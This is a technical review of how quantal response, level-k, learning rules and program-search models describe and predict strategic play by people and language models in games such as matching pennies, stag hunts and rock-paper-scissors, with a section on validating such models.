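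Predictions also depend on the level-0 rule. If a level-0 Column player chose Heads less than 20% of the time, a level-1 Row player would switch to Tails. Richer level-0 rules have improved predictions of human play, but a sufficiently flexible rule might include strategic reasoning unnoticed. To prevent this, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, propose allowing only rules that reduce each outcome to a single number and use nothing else. They prove that no such rule can be strategic by their definition, which requires a player to respond both to its own payoffs and to the other player's. Aiming for the highest joint earnings would qualify as a level-0 rule. Choosing the first action on the list might also qualify, and it seems a more realistic starting point for some language models than choosing uniformly at random.

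### Combining both kinds of error

Quantal level-k drops both assumptions. Players reason in levels, but each level responds with logit noise. Wright and Leyton-Brown's 2013 version has five parameters: the shares of levels 1 and 2, the precision of each of those levels, and the precision that level-2 players attribute to level-1 players, which may differ from the actual one. With every precision set to 1, a level-1 Row player in the running example picks Heads 82% of the time. A level-2 Column player responds by picking Heads 35% of the time.

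Wright and Leyton-Brown compared these models on 13,863 human choices in 142 two-player games, scoring each model on games not used to fit it. QRE predicted better in some of the source experiments, and level-k and cognitive hierarchy in others. Quantal level-k predicted best among the standard models on the pooled data and in most of the separate experiments. This suggests that noisy choice and shallow reasoning are separate features of human play. The same combination may not suit language models, whose errors may have other causes, such as the order in which options are listed.

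### Fitting a model by maximum likelihood

Researchers usually choose a model's parameters by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values under which the observed choices were most probable. Suppose Row chooses Heads in 72 of 100 conversations and Column in 35 of 100. For any λ, we solve the two QRE equations for *p* and *q* and then calculate the logarithm of the probability of these choices:

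log L = 72 ln p + 28 ln(1 − p) + 35 ln q + 65 ln(1 − q)

| Model | log L |
|---|---|
| Coin tossing (λ = 0) | −138.6 |
| QRE, λ = 1 | −124.4 |
| QRE, λ = 1.3 | −124.1 |
| QRE, λ = 2 | −124.8 |
| QRE, λ = 5 | −130.3 |
| Nash equilibrium | −140.1 |

The best-fitting λ is about 1.3. The usual 95% interval, which includes every λ with a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the best, runs from about 0.65 to 2.6, so two hundred choices do not determine λ very precisely. Nash equilibrium does slightly worse than coin tossing here because its forecast for Column is too extreme.

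In 82% of Wright and Leyton-Brown's games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that somebody chose, so the likelihood of the data was zero. They could score equilibrium only by adding some probability that players choose at random. QRE avoids this problem because it gives every action positive probability at any finite λ.

### What λ measures

The size of λ, which economists often call a rationality parameter, depends on the units of the payoffs, because λ appears in the logit formula only multiplied by a payoff. If the same 200 choices had come from a game with all payoffs doubled, the best-fitting λ would be about 0.65 instead of 1.3. Similarly, a λ of 0.01 with payoffs in cents is equivalent to a λ of 1 with payoffs in dollars. (Wright and Leyton-Brown's example of this conversion divides by 100 when it should multiply.) Wright and Leyton-Brown dealt with the problem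 by converting all their payoffs to expected cents before fitting. Another solution is to report λ multiplied by a typical payoff difference in the game.

If λ were a fixed trait of the player, raising the stakes would change behaviour. At λ = 1, multiplying all payoffs in the running example by ten has the same effect as raising λ to 10, which reduces Row's rate of Heads from 72% to 57% and Column's from 39% to 21%. When Foster increased the dollar amounts tenfold, no language model's average rate moved by more than 4.4 percentage points. Since the choices hardly changed, the fitted λ would have to fall by about 90% with each tenfold increase. No money was at stake, so the models may have responded only to the ratios between the amounts.

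Sampling temperature also affects λ, because a language model draws tokens by a rule of the same form as the logit rule, with the inverse of the temperature, 1/T, in place of λ. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, point out that if the model's token scores were proportional to expected payoffs, λ would be proportional to 1/T. They asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that has since been retired, to guess which of two boxes a coloured ball had come from, a task with no opponent. They used 400 versions of the task and collected 20 replies to each. The fitted λ was close to infinite at a temperature of 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1.

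Changing the temperature, a software setting, changed the measured "rationality" of the same network. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised λ by only 48%, whereas the formula implies that λ should double. Perhaps the scores were not proportional to expected payoffs, or the model made some of its errors at every temperature.

Pooling different prompts can also distort λ. In Foster's game, Gemma 4's immediate answers averaged 50% because its choice depended entirely on the order of the actions. A researcher who fitted a logit rule to the pooled choices would get a λ of 0 as long as the payoffs favoured one of the actions, and might conclude that the model chose at random, even though its choice was perfectly predictable from the prompt. Foster's tests rejected the hypothesis of a single choice probability across the twelve wordings in 35 of 36 cases. For reasons like these, Pechon-Elkins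 and Chun treat their estimates of λ only as summaries of how sharply choices responded to one payoff formula.

### Truncated QRE fitted to 22 models

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tried to separate a model's depth of reasoning from the effect of the game. They used truncated QRE, in which reasoning levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, and a level-k player chooses by the logit rule with precision λ_k = γk. Deeper reasoners therefore make fewer errors. They interpret τ as reasoning ability and γ as the influence of the context.

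The 22 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, included GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1. They played 13 one-shot games, including stag hunts, prisoner's dilemmas and games with hidden payoffs. Jia and colleagues prompted each model to maximize its own number in the payoff matrix and to reply with only a row or column. They ran each game 30 times at a temperature of 1 and fitted τ and γ separately for each game.

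GPT-o3-mini had the highest τ, alone or tied, in seven games, GPT-o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. (The paper credits GPT-o1 with four, apparently leaving out two ties.) But no model did well everywhere:

| Model | Competitive game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
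| Granite 3.1 MoE (3 billion parameters) | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.90 |

It is hard to believe that GPT-o1 reasons at nearly five levels in one game and at almost none in another, or that a very small model reasons more deeply than GPT-o1 about the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, every level above 0 leans towards defection, so truncated QRE always predicts defection at least half the time. A model that mostly cooperates therefore gets a τ near zero, whether it chose at random, cared about the other player or expected a similar player to cooperate too.

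The stag hunt with high payoffs has the same problem. Two stag hunters get 20 each and a lone one gets nothing, while a hare hunter gets 7 if the other hunts stag and 5 if not. Against a level-0 player, who chooses by coin toss, stag earns 10 on average and hare 6, so players at every level above 0 lean towards stag. But hunting hare is the best response if a player expects the other to hunt hare. Three models, including DeepSeek-V3, had a τ of 0.003 or less in this game. They may have expected the worse equilibrium, where both hunt hare, or perhaps just a cautious partner, without reasoning any less.

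The data also can't always separate τ from γ. In a symmetric game with two actions, truncated QRE uses two parameters to fit a single number, the rate at which players choose the first action. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, for example, a defection rate of 90% fits a τ of roughly 1.6 if γ is very large and roughly 2.5 if γ is 1. When all 30 replies are the same and match the action that higher levels prefer, a larger τ always fits better, so no finite value is best. A value of 4.225 or 4.226 appears 14 times across seven models in the table of results, probably in cases like this. The formula for beliefs is also questionable, because it multiplies the lower levels' probabilities together where a cognitive hierarchy would average them, and the products don't generally add up to 1.

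Context affected τ even though γ was supposed to account for it. One version of the competitive game nearly doubled the payoffs. If choices had stayed the same, γ should have roughly halved and τ should have barely changed. But τ fell from 3.60 to 1.44 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and rose from 0.08 to 1.20 for DeepSeek-R1. Some of this may be chance, since each figure comes from only 30 runs.

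Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised some scores and lowered others. In the basic competitive game, Claude 3 Opus went from 1.13 to 4.26 and GPT-4o from 1.54 to 0.51. Jia and colleagues conclude that the instruction mainly helps models with low initial scores. But when scores are noisy, low ones tend to rise and high ones tend to fall on a second measurement even if nothing has changed, so this pattern is weak evidence for their conclusion.

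They also gave the models personas and report, for example, that GPT-4o's τ was about 0.27 higher with a female persona than with a male one. Of the 484 such estimates (22 models times 22 persona features), about 30 are marked significant at the 5% level, compared with about 24 expected by chance alone.

### Correlated QRE

Logit QRE assumes that players make their errors independently. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, drop this assumption by starting from correlated equilibrium and allowing players some gain from disobeying the device that recommends their actions. Let ρ be the probability of each combination of actions. For player *i*, a recommended action *a* and any alternative *a′*, they require

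Σ ρ(a, b)[u(a′, b) − u(a, b)] ≤ γ(i, a),

where the sum runs over the other players' actions *b*, and *u* is player *i*'s payoff. The limit γ(i, a) is called slack. Many distributions may satisfy these conditions, so the model picks the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most even one. This gives exactly one prediction for each set of slacks.

With no slack, the prediction for the running example is the Nash equilibrium. If both players instead choose by tossing a coin, Row would gain 1.5 on average by switching to Heads whenever Row's coin lands on Tails. Tails comes up half the time, so a slack of 0.75 on Row's Tails is enough to make coin tossing the prediction.

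The fullest version has a separate slack for each action of each player. Zhao and colleagues fitted it to published data on people in twelve two-by-two games and to 201,600 decisions they collected from six OpenAI deployments in the same games. Their main text describes the deployments as GPT-5.x, but the appendix lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, each with its mini version. They also collected decisions in larger games. The table shows the average KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted frequencies are from the observed ones and is zero for a perfect fit.

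| Data | Distributions fitted | Correlated QRE | Logit QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, two-by-two games | 12 | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| AI pairs, two-by-two games | 432 | 0.2353 | 0.2425 |
| People combined with AI, two-by-two games | 144 | 0.1001 | 0.0890 |
| AI pairs, three to seven actions each | 147 | 1.09 | 3.43 |
| AI trios, three actions each | 56 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Correlated QRE fitted better on average in every row except the third. Two of the seven games account for almost all of its lead in the fourth row. In those two, logit QRE gave almost no probability to actions that some models chose. Across the other five, the averages are about 1.14 and 1.20.

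In one of the five-action games, logit QRE beat correlated QRE in 16 of 21 comparisons and lost one. It also did better when pairs from the GPT-5 family put 98% to 99% of their play on the only pure equilibrium of a three-action game. With a high enough λ, logit QRE's prediction can get very close to such concentrated play, whereas correlated QRE's prediction stayed more spread out. In the human data, the difference between the two models was statistically clear in only five of the twelve games, and correlated QRE did better in four of those.

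The AI data are poorly suited to testing for correlation. Each decision came from a separate call with no history, no signal that both players could see and no information about which model the other player was. Some pairs came from the same scheduled match, and the researchers paired the other decisions afterwards. Such calls are independent once the prompts are fixed, so any correlation must come from chance or from something the paired prompts shared, such as the order of the action labels.

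In the human–AI pairs, the people and AI systems never played each other. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the frequencies of human choices by those of AI choices, which makes the two sets of choices independent by construction. Logit QRE also assumes independence, so its win in that row is little evidence of how people and AI systems would play together.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they scored each model on the same frequencies they fitted it to, which favours models with more parameters. In a two-by-two game, correlated QRE has four slacks, although only three of the four outcome probabilities are free because they must add up to 1. Logit QRE has one parameter, λ. With 200 pairs of decisions, an extra parameter that fits only chance typically improves the KL score by about 1/400, or 0.0025. Two such parameters would account for 0.005 of correlated QRE's 0.0073 lead on AI pairs.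 The human data contain thousands of pairs per game, so chance is a much less likely explanation there.

Even with four parameters, correlated QRE cannot fit every pattern of play. The slacks can only loosen the conditions, and the model then selects the most even distribution those conditions allow. In the running example, no set of slacks makes Row play Heads more than about 60% of the time. Correlated QRE therefore can't match a Row player who chooses Heads 72% of the time and an independent Column player who does so 39% of the time, although logit QRE can with one parameter.

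## Models of learning, written by hand and found by program search

QRE, level-k and cognitive hierarchy give each player one fixed set of probabilities. That is enough for a single round, but in a repeated game players react to what has already happened. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always plays the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one, and the opponent chooses at random. Over many rounds, the player uses each move about a third of the time. A model without memory can't do better than giving each move a probability of one third, but a model that remembers the previous round can predict every move after the first.

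A learning model keeps a running summary of earlier rounds and uses it to assign a value to each action. The main models economists have written by hand differ in what this summary contains.

### Fictitious play and reinforcement learning

In *fictitious play*, a player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, treats these frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy and chooses a best response. In *reinforcement learning*, a player ignores what the opponent did and favours the actions that have paid well so far. (Developers also train language models by a method called reinforcement learning. Here the term refers only to a model of how a player chooses.)

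Suppose Row and Column play three rounds of the unequal game of matching pennies, in which Row wins 4 for matching on Heads and 1 for matching on Tails.

| Round | Row plays | Column plays | Row earns | Row's other action would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Tails | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Tails | Tails | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Tails | Heads | 0 | 4 |

Column has played Heads in one round out of three. Under fictitious play, Heads is worth 4 × ⅓ = 1.33 to Row and Tails is worth 0.67, so Row plays Heads in round 4. Under reinforcement learning, Row has averaged 0 from its one try at Heads and 0.5 from its two tries at Tails, so it plays Tails.

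The models differ because reinforcement learning leaves out the prize of 4 that Row missed in round 3. If Row credited each action with what it would have earned in every round, Heads would average 1.33 and Tails 0.67, which are the values from fictitious play. A player can therefore follow fictitious play by tracking forgone payoffs, without thinking about the opponent.

### Experience-weighted attraction

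Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, built a model that includes both rules as special cases. Each action *j* has an attraction A_j, and N measures the player's accumulated experience. After every round, both change as follows:

N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1

A_j(t) = [φN(t − 1)A_j(t − 1) + w_jπ_j(t)] / N(t)

Here π_j(t) is the payoff that action *j* earned, or would have earned, in round *t*. The weight w_j is 1 for the action the player chose and δ for the others. A φ below 1 gives older payoffs less weight, and ρ determines whether attractions behave like averages (ρ = φ) or running totals (ρ = 0). The logit rule then converts the attractions into choice probabilities.

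If δ, φ and ρ are all 1 and N starts at 0, the attractions are the values from fictitious play. If δ is 0, the player learns only from the moves it made, and the model becomes a simple form of reinforcement learning, as *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) points out. With δ at 0.5, and φ and ρ at 0.9, the three rounds above give these attractions:

| After round | N | Attraction of Heads | Attraction of Tails |
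|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

In round 3, N rises to 0.9 × 1.9 + 1 = 2.71. Row did not play Heads, so it counts only half of the prize of 4 that Heads would have earned, and the attraction of Heads rises to (0 + 0.5 × 4)/2.71 = 0.74. Tails earned nothing, so its attraction falls to (0.9 × 1.9 × 0.76)/2.71 = 0.48. With a precision of 1, Row's probability of playing Heads rises from 32% before the round to 56% after it.

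Camerer and Ho fitted the model to part of three sets of human data and used it to predict the rest. The estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so people seem to learn from payoffs they missed, but less than from payoffs they received. The combined model usually beat both special cases, though belief-based models did better in some games where the payoffs always add up to the same total.

The learning model that Erev and Roth used to predict ten such games is simpler. It gives forgone payoffs full weight, and each new payoff makes up 45% of an action's updated value, so the last three rounds account for 83% of the weight. It also divides differences in value by the player's recent regret, which is a weighted average of how far payoffs fell short of the best available. Regret is in the same units as the payoffs, so doubling all payoffs eventually makes no difference to the predictions,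 which avoids the problem that λ depends on the units.

All these rules use only past play. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting would have earned more in every past round, so fictitious play always defects. But in an experiment that Erev and Roth describe, cooperation among people who kept the same partner rose from about 30% as they gained experience. To explain this, a model must also represent how a choice now will affect what the partner does later.

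### Fitting these rules to language models

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) compared fictitious play and reinforcement learning as models of agents trying to agree on a letter. They placed sixteen copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on a network where each had three neighbours. In each round, two neighbours each picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt showed its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions.

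In the sample prompt, an agent has chosen M, P and P while its partners chose Y, P and J. Under fictitious play, Y, P and J each have a one-third chance of success, so each is worth 0 points on average, and every other letter is worth −50. Under reinforcement learning, P is worth 25, because it succeeded once and failed once, and M is worth −50. The eight letters the agent has never tried are all worth 0, so Y is worth no more than X even though a partner has chosen Y.

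Across 432 simulations, fictitious play predicted the agents' choices better than reinforcement learning did at every memory length, especially the shortest. This is unsurprising because this version of reinforcement learning discards useful information about partners. The instructions also told agents to use their history to decide which letter was most likely to succeed next, which is almost a description of fictitious play. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave the same prompt, with 240 of the histories, to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which picked the same letter as Gemini 95% and 94% of the time, respectively.

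*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* shows that changing the prompt can change which learning rule best fits a language model's play. The models played 150 rounds as an employee who can work or shirk, against a program playing an employer who decides whether to inspect. When the prompt only asked for a choice, reinforcement learning best fitted DeepSeek and GPT-4.1. When it asked them to predict the employer's action first, fictitious play best fitted DeepSeek and "influence play" best fitted GPT-4.1. Influence play adds to fictitious play an estimate of how the player's own choices affect the opponent. It also best fitted people and GPT-5, though neither was asked to predict first.

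The best of the candidate learning rules may still describe an agent's behavior poorly. The reinforcement learning model fitted to DeepSeek chose to work in 66% of simulated rounds, whereas DeepSeek itself chose to work in 1.4%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 59% and 4.8%. Both language models almost always shirked, so their choices contained little information about how they learned.

### Rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots

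Economists and psychologists wrote these rules to describe people, and a language model may learn in a way that none of the rules captures. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore had a computer search for new models of how people and four language models play rock-paper-scissors.

The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Wang and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B each play 20 games against every bot, for 90,000 choices per model. They collected these data in late 2025, and more capable models have since been released.

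Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time. The simplest played whatever would beat its own previous move, so it went from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The most complex chose its next move based on the result of the last round and how it had last changed its move. The other eight counted patterns in the player's moves and played to beat the move they predicted. A player could exploit any of the 15 bots by working out what it was tracking.

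Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did. No player did much better than chance against the most complex fixed rule. People and GPT OSS 120B also stayed near chance against the next two most complex rules, which depended on the result of the previous round, while the three stronger models did better. The stronger models found the bots' patterns sooner, but people eventually reached similar win rates. GPT OSS 120B won less often as the game went on, perhaps because it could not use a long history well. Against the two hardest pattern-counting bots, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than random play would have, and the stronger models won only slightly more often.

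### How the search works

Wang and colleagues adapted a method from Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*. Their search system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, starts from a short Python program that gives each move an equal probability, which is the Nash equilibrium. A language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, proposes changes to the code. The system then repeats the following steps:

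1. It fits the new program's parameters, at most ten, to recorded games by maximum likelihood.
2. It scores the program on how well it predicts games that were not used for that fit.
3. It also scores how complicated the code is, using a standard measure based on the number of operations and variables.
4. It shows Gemini some of the earlier programs with their scores and asks for another improvement.

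Wang and colleagues used half of the games for the search and kept the other half for the final comparison. They measured prediction by normalized likelihood, which is roughly the typical probability that a program gave to the move the player made. Equilibrium scores exactly one third for every player.

For each player, many programs predicted about equally well but differed greatly in length. To interpret the results, Wang and colleagues therefore chose the simplest program whose score was within 0.005 of the best.

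### The discovered programs against three baselines

All the fitted models predicted much better than equilibrium did. The best discovered programs also clearly beat an extended version of experience-weighted attraction at predicting people and all four language models. They predicted people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as a recurrent neural network, a flexible model that is hard to interpret, and they predicted the other three language models better than the network did. Wang and colleagues think the network overfitted, learning accidental features of the games it was trained on.

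The comparison may be weaker evidence against experience-weighted attraction than it seems. The extended version keeps separate attractions for every possible history of the last two rounds. With three moves and two players, there are 3⁴ = 81 such histories, so each comes up fewer than four times on average in a 300-round game. A version that used only the last round would have nine histories, and each would come up about 33 times. It might have predicted better, and it would have been closer to the discovered programs, most of which assign values to moves based on what both players did in the previous round.

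The discovered programs still left much unexplained. The simple program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, against 0.333 for equilibrium and a maximum of 1. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten and collected new games, the same program scored 0.462. This decline removes almost a fifth of the program's advantage over equilibrium, though they call it relatively minor.

They also tested whether a program found for one player could predict another after its parameters were refitted. Programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable, with differences of at most 0.017 from the best program for each player. The program for people predicted language models significantly worse than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs were also significantly worse than the program for people at predicting people. GPT OSS 120B's program predicted the other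 players poorly. Because the parameters were refitted, these gaps reflect differences in the programs' structure.

### What the programs contain

Every selected program combines a form of reinforcement learning with a model of the opponent. The programs differ most in what the opponent model records.

| Player | Wins compared with people | Opponent model | Learns from moves it did not make? |
|---|---|---|---|
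| People | – | 3 numbers: how often the opponent plays each move | No |
| GPT OSS 120B | Fewer | 3 numbers, as for people | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | More | 3 × 3 table: which move follows each move | Yes |
| GPT 5.1 | More | 3 × 3 × 3 table: which move follows each pair of moves | Yes |

This could matter against the simplest bot, for example. It plays each move a third of the time, so counting its moves doesn't help predict the next one. A 3 × 3 table would soon show that scissors usually follows paper, so rock is the right reply after paper. The program for people can also learn to play rock after paper, but only by trying it and finding that it wins. That would fit people's slower start and similar final win rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger language models won more because their opponent models were larger.

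They describe the programs as hypotheses that the predictions support, not as the true mechanism by which people or language models choose, and propose looking inside the networks for corresponding computations. This caution is justified, because different programs can make nearly the same predictions. Gemini's programs look back one move and GPT 5.1's looks back two, yet each predicts the other model's games almost as well as its own model's. The data are therefore weak evidence about which table either model uses, if it uses one.

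The search may also favour familiar ideas. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on theories designed for people, but in their published prompt they asked for "candidate models of human behavior" from an expert in behavioural game theory. Nearly all the well-fitting programs they checked for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained a form of reinforcement learning, and most contained an opponent model. These ideas are therefore useful for prediction, but Gemini's training data already included them. A structure that no one has described would be harder for Gemini to find.

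The program for people has no counterfactual learning, and this result needs the same caution. Camerer and Ho's estimates imply that people do learn from the payoffs they would have received for actions they didn't choose. The program may omit this because people behave differently in rock-paper-scissors, or because its opponent model already produces the same effect and the search penalized extra code.

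The language models and people also received different information. The language models were given a complete record of all previous rounds and told to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw both moves after each round and had to remember the earlier ones, but they had been told that the bots' strategies were fixed. The written record may therefore partly explain the larger opponent models. *Assessing mentalization* acknowledges a similar imbalance in its experiments, where only the language models could see recent outcomes. Giving people the same record, or showing the models only the latest round and their own notes, would help separate memory from skill.

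All the results come from one game against bots. Wang and colleagues note that the human program describes average behaviour, and that expert players might use more complex opponent models. They classify every player as level-1, because none of the programs includes an opponent that models the player in return. *Assessing mentalization* reached a different conclusion about GPT-5, a close relative of GPT 5.1, finding that a model with several layers of strategic reasoning fitted it best. That study also used rock-paper-scissors, but with bots that reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2. GPT-5's scores rose with the bots' level, while people's fell slightly. The two results are compatible if GPT-5 reasons more deeply only when doing so improves its score against its opponent, but the difference could also come from the candidate models compared in each study.

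### Three fixed rules in a stag hunt

A different approach is to write down a few rules, fix their constants in advance and count how often players follow them. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) did this with groups of two, three or five copies of the same language model playing a repeated stag hunt. An agent that chose stag received 4 if enough players chose stag and nothing otherwise, while an agent that chose hare always received 2. The agents chose in turn, and each could see the choices reported before its own.

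For some agents, the software reversed the choice before anyone else saw it and had the model write a new justification to match. The reversed choice also counted towards the result. No agent knew that this could happen. In groups of five that needed three members to hunt stag, the success rate fell from 97% with one corrupted agent to 12% with four. If the original choices had counted instead, it would have fallen only to 78%. Most of the drop was therefore a direct effect of the reversals, not of agents losing trust in each other.

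Liu and colleagues compared the uncorrupted agents' choices with three rules. Each rule estimates the probability *q* that another agent will report stag, and chooses stag if that value of *q* makes success at least 50% likely. When success requires three of five agents, *q* must be at least about 0.39.

- The *naive* rule sets *q* to the share of stag reports so far in the current round.
- The *carryover* rule also uses the previous round. It averages the last estimate with 0.5 and gives the result the weight of two reports.
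- The *outcome-alignment* rule works like carryover but gives less weight to agents whose earlier reports did not match the group's result.

Suppose the last round went well and ended with an estimate of 0.9, but the first agent in the new round reports hare. The naive rule sets *q* to 0, so the second agent should choose hare. The carryover rule starts from (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 and updates to (2 × 0.7 + 0)/3 = 0.47, so the second agent should choose stag.

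Of 2,852 choices, the naive rule matched 82.9%, carryover 84.6% and outcome alignment 85.0%. Carryover matched about 48 more choices than the naive rule, and outcome alignment matched about 11 more than carryover. GPT-5.2's choices matched outcome alignment 95.7% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B's matched each rule only about 62% of the time. The naive rule did best for Kimi K2.5. Liu and colleagues don't conclude that the models hold or update beliefs in any of these ways.

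Liu and colleagues did not tune the constants, so a high match rate can't be the result of overfitting, but a low one may only mean that the constants were wrong. In the example above, giving the previous round the weight of one report instead of two would lower *q* to 0.35 and change the prediction to hare. If they had fitted the constants to half of the groups and tested them on the other half, the carryover rule might have beaten the naive one more clearly.

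The match rates are also hard to judge without simpler rules for comparison. The prompt told agents to help the group reach the best equilibrium, and they often chose stag, so a rule that always predicted stag might have matched many of the same choices. All three rules rely on estimates of what others will do. Comparing them with a rule based on the agent's own past payoffs would have tested whether the reports mattered, as the comparison between fictitious play and reinforcement learning did in the naming game.

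## Validating a descriptive model

A descriptive model, such as QRE or a learning rule, should replace equilibrium as a forecast only if it predicts choices better than both equilibrium and simpler rules do, on data not used to fit it. It must also rule out some possible results, because a model that could fit any data gains no support from fitting the data observed. People can rely on it outside the original experiment only if it still predicts well when the payoffs, the prompt or the language model change.

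### Scores and reference points

Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison of models of human play is a good template. It scores forecasts by likelihood rather than by the number of correct guesses. Suppose a language model plays Heads 72% of the time, and three forecasters put the probability of Heads at 55%, 72% and 99%. If each just names the likelier action, all three say Heads and are right 72% of the time. To score the probabilities instead, we take the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to each action that occurred, reverse its sign and average over all the choices. The three errors are then 0.65, 0.59 and 1.30. The 99% forecast is therefore worse than a forecast of 50%, which requires no knowledge of the player and has an error of 0.69.

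An error of 0.65 means little without something to compare it with. Four reference points are useful:

| Reference point | How to calculate it | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | Give every action the same probability | The model has some predictive value |
| The player's own averages | Use the player's action frequencies in the training data | The model predicts how choices vary, not just their average |
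| Nash equilibrium with errors | Mix equilibrium with some random choice | The model improves on equilibrium |
| Best achievable predictor | Estimate separate frequencies for every situation | Nothing can beat it except by chance |

For the third, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated the probability of random choice, ε, from the training data. If equilibrium were a good forecast, ε would be small, but random choice made up well over half of the fitted prediction. When a game had several equilibria, they also scored the one that fitted the test data best. Even with this advantage, equilibrium predicted significantly worse than quantal level-k on the pooled data and in six of the ten source experiments.

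A language model's own averages can be at least as strong a baseline as equilibrium, as they were in the bluffing game Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited.

### What to hold out

The choice of test data determines what a good score means.

| Held out | What good predictions show |
|---|---|
| Random rounds | The model describes the sessions it was fitted to |
| Whole sessions | It predicts new sessions of the same game |
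| Whole games | It predicts play with new payoffs |
| Whole wordings | It predicts play when the prompt changes |
| Whole language models | It predicts players it was not fitted to |

Predicting randomly held-out rounds is the easiest test for a descriptive model to pass. If two copies of a language model cooperate in all ten rounds and nine of those rounds are in the training data, the rule "this pair cooperates" is enough to predict the tenth.

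Wright and Leyton-Brown divided their 142 games into ten parts, fitted each model to nine parts and scored it on the tenth, until every part had served as the test. They then repeated the procedure with nine new divisions. In an earlier version of the work, they had divided individual choices, so the same game could appear in both the fitting and test data. They switched to dividing whole games to protect better against overfitting. The same people could still appear in both sets, so the scores measure how well the models predict play in new games, not by new people. Similarly, an experiment on one language model can't measure how well a descriptive model predicts the choices of other language models.

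### Completeness

No theory can predict every toss of a fair coin, so a large error may reflect randomness in the player and not a fault in the theory. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, separate the two by calculating how much of the possible improvement over a naive forecast a model achieves:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

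Suppose players choose among three actions. Predicting uniform play gives an error of 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. If a descriptive model has an error of 0.95 and the best achievable predictor has an error of 0.90, the model's completeness is 0.15/0.20, or 75%. The typical probability given to the action that occurred is 33% under uniform play, 39% under the model and 41% under the best predictor. The model's accuracy looks poor in absolute terms, but it achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over uniform play.

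Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best achievable error with a lookup table, which records how often players chose each action in each game and predicts the same frequencies again. The table requires many choices per game, which are easier to collect from language models than from people because a researcher can send the same prompt thousands of times. It also requires the same games in the training and test data, so it estimates the best achievable error only for those games and doesn't measure how well anyone could predict choices in new ones.

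Completeness depends on the choice of games, so a researcher could make the same theory look mediocre or nearly perfect by choosing different ones. When Fudenberg and colleagues used the cognitive hierarchy model to predict people's actions, it was 68% complete for games without dominated actions and 97% complete for games in which one action did much better than the others against random play.

The best achievable accuracy also depends on what information the predictor has. When Gemma 4's immediate answers depended entirely on the order of the actions, a forecaster who saw only the payoffs could do no better than 50:50, but one who also saw the order would be right every time. The lookup table for language models therefore needs a separate entry for each combination of game and prompt.

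The earlier example of fitting QRE to 200 choices in the unequal game of matching pennies shows why high completeness isn't enough to validate a model. With λ at its best-fitting value, QRE is more than 99% complete, while Nash equilibrium scores about −10% because it predicts worse than coin tossing. But QRE's score comes from a single game and from the same choices used to fit λ. To judge how impressive the score is, we need to know what other data QRE could have fitted.

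### Restrictiveness

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure how flexible a model is by testing it on randomly generated patterns of play. The patterns meet mild conditions, such as that players don't choose a dominated action more than a third of the time. They fit the model to each pattern, then divide the fitted model's distance from the pattern by a naive forecast's distance from it. The average of these ratios is the model's *restrictiveness*. A value of 1 means the model fits the random patterns no better than the naive forecast does, and 0 means it fits all of them exactly.

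They applied both measures to people's first choices in 466 games with three actions per player. In the logit level-1 model, every player responds, with logit noise, as if the opponent chose at random.

| Model | Parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 43.6% | 0.915 |
| Logit level-1 | 1 | 72.7% | 0.930 |
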